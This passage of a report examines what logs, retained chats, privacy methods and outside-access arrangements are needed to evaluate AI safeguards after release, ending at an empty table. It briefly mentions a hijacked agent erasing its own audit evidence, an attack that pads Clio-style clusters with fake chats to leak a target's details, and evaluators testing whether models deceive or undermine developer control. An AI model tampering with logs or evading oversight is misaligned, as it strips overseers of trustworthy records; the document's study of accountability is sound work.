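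In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish the outside copy on a blockchain. Their software combines the hashes of a batch of events into a single value and publishes only that value, which keeps the events private. In tests on synthetic tasks, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. A change log has far fewer entries than a log of agents' actions, so the cost would be negligible.

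A company could prove that it chose its outcome measure in advance by publishing a hash of its evaluation plan before the release and the plan itself afterwards. Anyone could then check that the plan matches the hash.

Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. An evaluator can find some omissions by comparing the change log with the versions stamped on individual conversations. If conversations from 9 June are stamped with prompt 33 but the change log ends at prompt 32, the log is missing a change.

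### What agents add

An agent's log must also describe what the agent acted on, because the same command can be harmless in a test copy of a database and disastrous in the real one. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the software applied and the outcome, any human approval, what actually ran, what it changed, the information and environment involved, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task.

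Suppose a company starts requiring human approval before agents delete database tables, and unwanted deletions in the real database fall from 40 a month to 20. If agents proposed 1,000 deletions in that database each month, the rate of unwanted deletions per proposal fell from 4% to 2%. If engineers had moved half of the work to a test copy, so that proposals in the real database fell from 1,000 to 500, the rate stayed at 4%. The company can distinguish these cases only if it logged every proposed action, including blocked ones, and the environment in which each was proposed.

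Proposals differ over whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, can expose private or proprietary information, and may be off limits under suppliers' contracts. Actions and their effects are a better main outcome than reasoning for judging a safeguard, since a new model may write different reasoning but behave the same way. Reasoning is more useful for investigating why an agent took a particular action.

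Agents also make tampering a more immediate concern, because an attacker who takes over an agent might use it to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't alter.

The three main proposals complement one another, but none has a core field for whether users received a change at random:

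| | MedLog | Audit trail | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | One run of a model | One change, decision or incident | One action by an agent |
| Date of a change | Inferred from the versions on each run | Recorded directly | Inferred from the versions on each action |
| Who was exposed | User and patient | Scope of the rollout | Agent and environment |
| Outcome | Added later if available | Incidents and monitoring results | Immediate effect of the action |

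### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in recruitment. These rules would usually not cover a general chatbot, even if people in crisis write to it.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
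| 26 | Organisations that use the system must do the same |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules also covers logging. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, logging becomes mandatory on 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Digital Policy Alert lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of some AI in regulated products. But monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply to those products, so it can have little effect for now.

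A log that complied with Article 12 might still not show when a safeguard changed. The article requires logs to help identify risks and "substantial modifications", and to support monitoring. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that had always planned to adjust its filter could argue that a new threshold doesn't count as one. The Act lists minimum log contents only for biometric identification systems. That list includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, but not software versions.

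According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, logs usually include model versions, inputs, outputs, times and errors. With these records, an evaluator could probably date a change of model and see which uses came after it, but might not find a change of prompt or threshold. The paper argues that even these logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because they don't capture how the people exercised oversight. Nothing in Article 12 expressly requires the provider to record how it chose the users who received a change.

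In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on an example of a system built on another company's model. They found that the builder may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. The builder's log may also not show an update if the supplier changes the model but keeps its name.

The six-month minimum, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, is also short for this purpose. If a safeguard starts on 1 March and an evaluator asks for the logs on 1 October, a company that kept only the minimum has nothing from before about 1 April. To get eight weeks of baseline data, the evaluator would have to ask within about 18 weeks of the change. Six months of logs is also too little to estimate a yearly pattern. The weekly table of counts raises fewer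 privacy problems than the conversations, so a company could keep it for much longer.

The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The Commission could close some of these gaps by using the template to ask providers to list each safeguard's start date, scope and method of assignment, and to keep comparable figures from before and after that date.

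### What companies already publish

Some of the record is already public. OpenAI publishes release notes, and in 2024 Anthropic began publishing dated system prompts for its Claude apps. The dated prompts are particularly useful because outsiders can compare the exact wording before and after a change. Release notes are less dependable. They usually describe what a company considers newsworthy, and OpenAI's left out the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol.

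Outsiders can't learn a filter's threshold, or the share of accounts that had a change on a given day, from a prompt or a typical release note. Companies have a reason to keep thresholds secret, since attackers could use them. But for every safeguard, companies could still publish a version number, a start time and the percentage of accounts that have it. That would be enough for outsiders to know when to repeat a test.

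## How can conversations be kept and analysed without exposing the people in them?

The minimal record for a crisis safeguard includes 5,000 stored conversations per group each week. People write things in these conversations that they may have told nobody else, and a company that stores the conversations can later lose control of them.

Character.AI, an app in which users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It put its platform up for sale together with private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). About 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, some of whom had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The data also included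 the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the proposed agreement did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the information.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that chat histories will move with the platform so people can keep using their accounts, but that no accounts or data of users under 18 will move. The bankruptcy court plans to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

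Leaving out minors' accounts protects minors, but it also removes the records an evaluator would need most. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, and only minors' records from before and after that date could show what they did instead. If the company had kept weekly counts by age group, it could provide much of that evidence without sharing any chats.

### How long companies keep chats

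The table gives the main periods in the three companies' published terms as of late 2025. The companies all revise these terms from time to time.

| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default; users can change this |
| Temporary or incognito chats | 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
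| Business accounts | Set by the customer | Set by the customer | Set by the customer |
| Developer interface | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |

All three also offered some business customers zero retention, under which the company stores neither the prompt nor the reply once it has answered.

A 30-day retention limit is too short for nearly every study design in this field. If an evaluator wants eight weeks of conversations from before a safeguard and eight weeks from after it, the company will have only about four weeks of the earlier conversations on the day the safeguard starts, and none a month later. Google's 72-hour period may not include any part of a weekend.

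Keeping conversations for eighteen months is more useful, but the evaluator still has to work quickly. If a safeguard starts on 1 June 2026 and the evaluator wants a full year of earlier data to estimate the seasonal pattern, the first of those conversations will be deleted at the beginning of December 2026. That is six months after the safeguard starts, and the evaluator will spend three of those months waiting for results.

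Companies keep some conversations longer for reasons that make them a poor sample. Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep chats for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules, and Google's allowed up to three years for chats that human reviewers had seen. An evaluator who relied on flagged chats would be studying the flagging system as well as the users. If the company began flagging milder conversations, the average conversation in the archive would look less harmful.

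### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. This storage limitation rule sets no fixed number of days. Under the purpose limitation rule, a company that collected chats to answer users can't later use them for something incompatible with that purpose. Users can also ask the company to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on.

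The law treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for and permits longer storage, provided the company applies safeguards such as collecting no more than it needs and replacing names with codes. The company may also refuse an erasure request if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

It is debatable whether a company's study of its own safeguard counts as scientific research under the GDPR. The regulation's preamble favours a broad reading that includes privately funded work, but a regulator might decide that an internal product test doesn't qualify. Crisis conversations also reveal information about health, which the GDPR protects more strongly. A company generally needs a basis in EU or national law to use that information for research without consent.

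Statistics are a safer option. The GDPR's preamble describes the result of statistical work as aggregate data that isn't used for decisions about a particular person. A weekly table of bad replies fits that description well. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company can keep such a table indefinitely if nobody can use it to identify anyone. Replacing names with codes doesn't make a conversation anonymous, since a person's job, town and rare illness may be enough to identify them.

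### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case has tested these ideas on a far larger scale than any safety study. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Enterprise customers and those with zero retention were not affected. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. For more than four months OpenAI held an unusually complete record of consumer chats, covering the release of GPT-5 in August. The record was of little use for evaluating safeguards, because OpenAI let only a small legal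 and security team see it.

The parties then disagreed about what sample of chat logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She refused to reconsider in December, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown a risk to privacy once it had de-identified the chats and a protective order restricted their use. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the court had played down its users' privacy and that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate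 to the needs of the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026.

De-identifying the conversations was slow, and the publishers say it damaged the evidence. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter of 14 November that the work was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month. O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those selected for the sample, and redacted the rest until they were "unusable". Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026) gives the alleged number of automatic redactions as about 19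 billion, or 950 per conversation. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

Whoever is right, the dispute illustrates two problems a safety evaluator would face. One is that redaction can remove the outcome being measured. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that the publishers say OpenAI blacked out web addresses of their sites and articles, and those addresses were part of what the publishers were looking for. Software that hides telephone numbers to protect users could likewise hide crisis hotline numbers in a chatbot's replies. If a company switched on such software in the month it introduced a safeguard, the hotlines would seem to disappear. The company can avoid this by counting hotlines before redacting, or by exempting a list of public numbers.

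Replacing deleted conversations can also distort a sample. If people are more likely to delete chats about suicide than chats about cooking, each replacement makes the sample look slightly safer.

In October 2026 OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 if the sample is sound. OpenAI had built a safeguard to limit such copying, and the publishers allege that while building it, OpenAI studied two earlier de-identified samples of about 10 million and 78 million conversations. Even 20 million conversations might not show whether the safeguard worked. If it had started halfway through the sample, with 16 of the copies before that point and 8 after, chance alone would produce a split at least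 that uneven 15% of the time.

The court has not yet decided the main question of the case, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide it without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### Analysing chats without reading them

The court protected users by restricting who could read the conversations. Companies can go further and design an analysis in which no person reads them. Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four main steps:

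1. **Extract.** A language model reads each conversation and writes down a few features, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each short description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. **Apply a minimum size.** The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few different users.
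4. **Summarise.** A model gives each remaining group a title and description, again without private details, and another check removes descriptions that still reveal too much.

The analyst sees only the groups, their descriptions and their sizes. A person who wrote about losing a job at a particular factory might be counted as one of 2,000 people in a group called "seeking support after redundancy". In Anthropic's test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

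Clio is good at finding patterns nobody thought to look for, but several of its features make before-and-after comparisons difficult. If an analyst clusters March's and April's conversations separately, a group that covered both panic and insomnia in March may split in two in April, which would look like a large drop that never happened. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the groups in advance and assigning both months' conversations to them.

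The minimum group size also makes rare harms harder to measure. If the minimum is 50 conversations and a safeguard reduces a harmful pattern from 60 conversations to 40, the group disappears from the results and a fall of one third looks like complete success. Applying the monthly minimum to counts from longer periods would help, as would reporting "fewer than 50" instead of omitting the group.

Clio's privacy protection can also fail if the model doesn't follow its instructions or if an attacker fills a group with fake conversations. Someone who knows a few facts about a target can send the chatbot many conversations that resemble the target's, enough to bring the group up to the minimum size. The published description may then include a detail that only the real conversation contained. Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on a Clio-like system, using invented medical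 chats. Larger minimums and limits on how many conversations one account can contribute make the attack harder, but an attacker with many accounts can still attempt it.

### Adding noise to a weekly count

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what an attacker knows. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, let M be the procedure that produces the published result, and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if:

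Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely, so the result reveals very little about whether that person wrote to the chatbot. Fake conversations don't weaken the guarantee, because it holds for every possible set of other users.

For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The scale of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. Suppose a company publishes the weekly number of users who received a bad crisis reply, counting each user only once. One person can then change a week's figure by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the noise is within 30 of zero 95% of the time.

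| | True count | Noise | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before the safeguard | 200 | +9 | 209 |
| Week after | 150 | −6 | 144 |
| Change | −50 | | −65 |

With two noisy counts, the published change will be within about 41 of the true change 95% of the time. A real fall of 50 could therefore appear as anything from 9 to 91. If the counts were 2,000 and 1,500, the same noise would hardly matter. Differential privacy therefore obscures changes in a small group, such as teenagers in one country, much more than changes across a large product.

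Publishing a long series weakens privacy more than publishing a single comparison, because the same person may appear in every week. If a company publishes 52 weekly counts with ε = 0.1 each, the total for someone who appears every week is ε = 5.2, and that person's data could make a result up to 181 times as likely. To keep the total ε at 1, the company would have to raise the scale of the weekly noise to 52. The noise would then often reach 100 or more, which is too much for a count of 200.

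The company can lose less precision by publishing less. Its own analysts could run the interrupted time series analysis on exact counts inside a secure system and add noise only to the final estimate. Outsiders would get a more precise answer but could not check for rival explanations themselves. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a compromise called Urania, a system that produces Clio-like summaries with a differential privacy guarantee.

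### What to compute before deletion

A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can keep counts based on them for decades, but nobody can later regrade the conversations behind those counts. The company therefore has to decide within those 30 days what a later evaluator might want to know.

A table of scores preserves more than a table of passes and failures. Suppose the grader in the chatbot example gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 for how bad it is, and the company counts a reply as bad above 0.7:

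| Score | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 400 |
| Below 0.5 | 8,900 | 9,000 |

The number of bad replies falls by a third, from 900 to 600. If experts later decide that 0.5 is the right threshold, the same table shows a fall of only 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000. Many replies had apparently moved from clearly bad to borderline, which nobody could have discovered from the original totals alone.

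Besides recording the weekly counts and the grader's error rates, a company that wants to use replay has to generate and grade the old model's replies before it deletes the conversations. Whenever it replaces a grader, it should have the old and new graders score the same conversations. If the old grader marks 6% of a month's replies as bad and the new one marks 9%, an evaluator can multiply earlier figures by 1.5 to compare them with later ones. This works only if the ratio between the graders was the same in earlier months, which becomes less likely the further back the evaluator goes.

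Tables prepared in advance can only be used to answer questions that someone had already thought of. If psychiatrists conclude next year that a good reply should mention a trusted adult, the company can't apply that standard to deleted chats. To apply new standards to past conversations, it needs to keep a small sample of them in full, ideally from users who agreed to long storage. The sample needs to be held separately from the product and have a fixed date for deletion.

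### The people who are missing

Users who refuse permission or choose a temporary chat are missing from most of these analyses. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users (1%) are at risk of suicide. The company introduces alerts to families, and half of the at-risk users respond by opting out of data use. The analysts now see 500 at-risk users among 99,500, so the measured rate falls to about 0.5% even though nobody's condition has changed.

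If p is the true share at risk, a the share of at-risk users who remain visible, and b the share of everyone else who does, then:

measured share = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, the measured share is correct, however many people opt out. If they differ but each stays constant over time, the measured level is wrong but the proportional change is nearly right. For example, if half of the at-risk users were missing throughout, a true fall from 1% to 0.5% would appear as a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. The risk of error is greatest when the safeguard itself changes who opts out, as the alerts did.

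OpenAI's study of replay had several such gaps. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. For their main analyses, they excluded temporary chats, employees' own use, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface and the coding tool Codex, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software could not process. They state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. That traffic is a reasonable basis for comparing two models on ordinary chats but a weak one for estimating how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, because people who want to keep a conversation private have an obvious reason to use a temporary chat. It also provides no evidence of how a safeguard performs in outside developers' apps.

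An evaluator can rarely correct for missing users by calculation alone. If 20,000 of 100,000 users have opted out and 500 of the rest are at risk, the true share of users at risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%. Where the law and its promises to users allow, a company could narrow this range considerably by running its detector on every conversation before it is deleted and keeping only weekly totals for each privacy setting. It could also publish the share of traffic excluded each week, which would reveal less but take almost no effort. If that share jumped when a safeguard began, readers would know not to trust the measured improvement.

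Deletion by users can create a false trend even if no safeguard changes. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case run from December 2022 to November 2024 and omit deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm. Suppose crisis conversations make up 1% of chats every month, and each month users delete 3% of their remaining crisis conversations and 1% of the others. After two years, 48% of the first month's crisis conversations remain, and 79% of its other conversations. Crisis conversations then make up about 0.6% of what remains from the first month and 1% of the newest month, so their share seems to have grown by more than 60%, although it would have stayed at 1% if measured at the time.

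The same caution applies to records that users donate. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people used their right under the GDPR to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to the researchers. The 138,000 conversations date from December 2022 to January 2026, and participants had been active for an average of almost two years. The files include the time of each message and the model used, so an outsider can compare the same person's conversations before and after a change of model, which isn't possible with test accounts or most public collections.

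Karnam and colleagues found that health and mental health came up in a larger share of conversations with GPT-4o than with an early ChatGPT model. People probably became more willing to raise these subjects, but part of the increase could be because donors had deleted older chats about them. Asking donors how often they delete chats, and which kinds, would help estimate how much of the increase this explains. The sample is also too small to study rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a group of 300 would contain, on average, fewer than one such person.

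## Who gets to see the records, and on what terms?

A company that keeps every record an evaluation needs can still decide who reads them. Besides suing, outsiders can get records by working inside the company, running a joint study with it, using a legal right of access, or asking users to share their own chats. The value of each arrangement depends on what outsiders can see, who chooses the research question, who can block publication, and which retrospective designs the data would support.

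### METR at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

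METR had already been working there since August, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held roughly fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

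The question wasn't about a safeguard, but the method resembled an interrupted time series. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index before and after October 2025 and found that it had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the regression notation used earlier for a filter:

(β₁ + β₃) / β₁ = 1.9, so β₃ = 0.9 × β₁

Other ways of analysing the data gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, so METR's choices mattered at least as much as chance.

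Inside access was most useful for investigating the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would then have contributed 0.8, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2.

Readers can't check that reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

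Despite the redactions, METR published a judgment that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI used to keep more control over what outside testers published. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

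In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose terms of access differ.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will see selected models, saved versions from different stages of training, flagged behaviour and "training intervention records". If those records are dated, Apollo could compare the versions saved just before and just after a change in training. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

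Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

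METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review a selection of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the project's staff and decides whether to give them further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if OpenAI had released a model with a safeguard and kept the version without it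 in-house, Transluce could not publish a comparison of the two. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Those messages could be the only trace of an emergency change that nobody logged. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

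### Do the evaluators see past production data?

OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The resources it lists include source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not stored ChatGPT conversations or a dated list of changes to the product. An assessor who could see the source code's history might be able to reconstruct some of those changes, but would still lack the outcomes.

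Anthropic's arrangement is broader. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models and their training. Evaluators in that role could study a past safeguard in Claude, and employee-like access might include the necessary logs. METR's first assessment addressed a different question, so it does not show whether Anthropic would give outsiders access to users' conversations.

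Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The same is true of consumer safeguards. For example, nobody could learn from a model's weights that parental alerts take about three hours to start working.

### The auditors promised for December

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are ready.

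The pledge may also add little at the two companies that already have evaluators. Anthropic describes it as covering "auditors or evaluators", and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling it.

An audit of internal controls would usually establish whether a safeguard ran as the company described, which is only part of what an evaluator needs. Suppose a filter lowers the share of bad replies across all users from 9% to 8%, and an auditor finds that it reached only half of them. If the two halves were otherwise alike, the share fell by about two percentage points among users who had the filter. This finding would double the estimate of the filter's effect on each user, but it could not show that the filter caused the fall.

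### OpenAI's study with MIT

A joint study gives academics a say in the design. In 2024 OpenAI worked with MIT researchers to study how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use the chatbot daily.

In their joint research, OpenAI itself ran automated classifiers over millions of ordinary conversations, so that no person had to read them. MIT's team ran a month-long randomised trial in which participants used text or one of two kinds of voice and answered questionnaires. Outside readers therefore have independent evidence about the volunteers but depend on OpenAI for the figures on everyone else.

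Voice made no clear difference, while the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The voice result is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers assigned voice at random. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

The study also led to the idea of a safeguard that would remind people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside for months, until after reports of severe harm to some users.

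A second study of the same size could have tested the reminders. With half of 981 participants receiving them, researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this many standard deviations in an outcome such as loneliness:

2.8 × √(2 / 490) ≈ 0.18

That is a small effect by the usual conventions. A study of that size would still be far too small for rare outcomes such as suicidal planning.

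Researchers have the most influence if they join before the release. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends real-world trials of mental health effects with a cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials. Researchers who join before the rollout can ask the company to randomise the order in which users get the change, instead of having to accept whatever order the company used.

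Even a well-designed partnership depends on the company's consent. In the 2020 election studies, the academics had the final say over their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. The rapporteur, Michael Wagner, called this "independence by permission".

### A legal right of access in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Researchers may use the data to study systemic risks and to assess how well a platform's measures against those risks work, which is almost exactly what evaluating a safeguard involves.

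Researchers propose the question, and a national regulator decides whether they and their project qualify. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must then suggest an alternative. Researchers must publish their results free of charge, and the company has no right to approve them.

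Detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 give A/B test results as an example of data that researchers might request. Access to these results would let outsiders reanalyse randomised comparisons that a company has already run. But the regulator has up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, it will have deleted all those from before the application by the end of the 16 weeks, unless someone requires it to preserve them.

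The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated. X has been designated since 2023, so the right covers Grok's public account on X but not Grok's separate app. A vetted researcher could ask for the number of requests per hour by country and type of user, which outsiders lacked when they tried to judge the January restrictions. But the Commission's order to preserve X's data about Grok runs only to the end of 2026, and a researcher who applied in December might not get a decision until the spring.

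ChatGPT's position is less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation might cover only the search feature, which could exclude conversations about suicide that don't involve a web search.

### Secure rooms, remote queries and donated chats

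Researchers can analyse the real records without being given a copy. They can work in a secure room, physical or virtual, on machines that someone else controls, and take away only results that a reviewer has checked for private details.

With remote queries, researchers never see the records at all:

1. The company provides an artificial dataset with the same columns as the real one.
2. The researchers write their analysis and test it on the artificial data.
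3. The company runs the code on the real records.
4. It checks that the results identify nobody and returns them.

For the earlier comparison of teenagers and adults, the company would need to return only eight numbers: the counts of graded conversations and bad replies for each group, before and after the safeguard. The researchers could publish a hash of their code beforehand to rule out later changes.

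These methods protect users, but they make missing data hard to notice. In 2020 Facebook gave academics access to statistics on about 38 million web addresses shared on the site, with random noise added to protect privacy. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the statistics did not match a report Facebook had published on its most viewed content. Facebook then acknowledged that it had left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it could not identify. Academics had been using the data for more than a year, and findings that seemed to describe Americans on Facebook covered only the more politically engaged half.

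Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had published other figures to compare with the data. A chatbot company could make the same check possible by regularly publishing its total number of crisis conversations. If the company reported 100,000 for a week and a researcher's secure dataset contained 50,000, the researcher would know to ask about the rest.

When users donate their chats to researchers, as in Karnam and colleagues' study of 300 people's ChatGPT histories, the company doesn't control the analysis or publication. Companies could make these histories much more useful by adding the date each safeguard reached the account. Researchers could then compare donors who got a safeguard early with those who got it late.

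| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who picks the question | Who can hold back results | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
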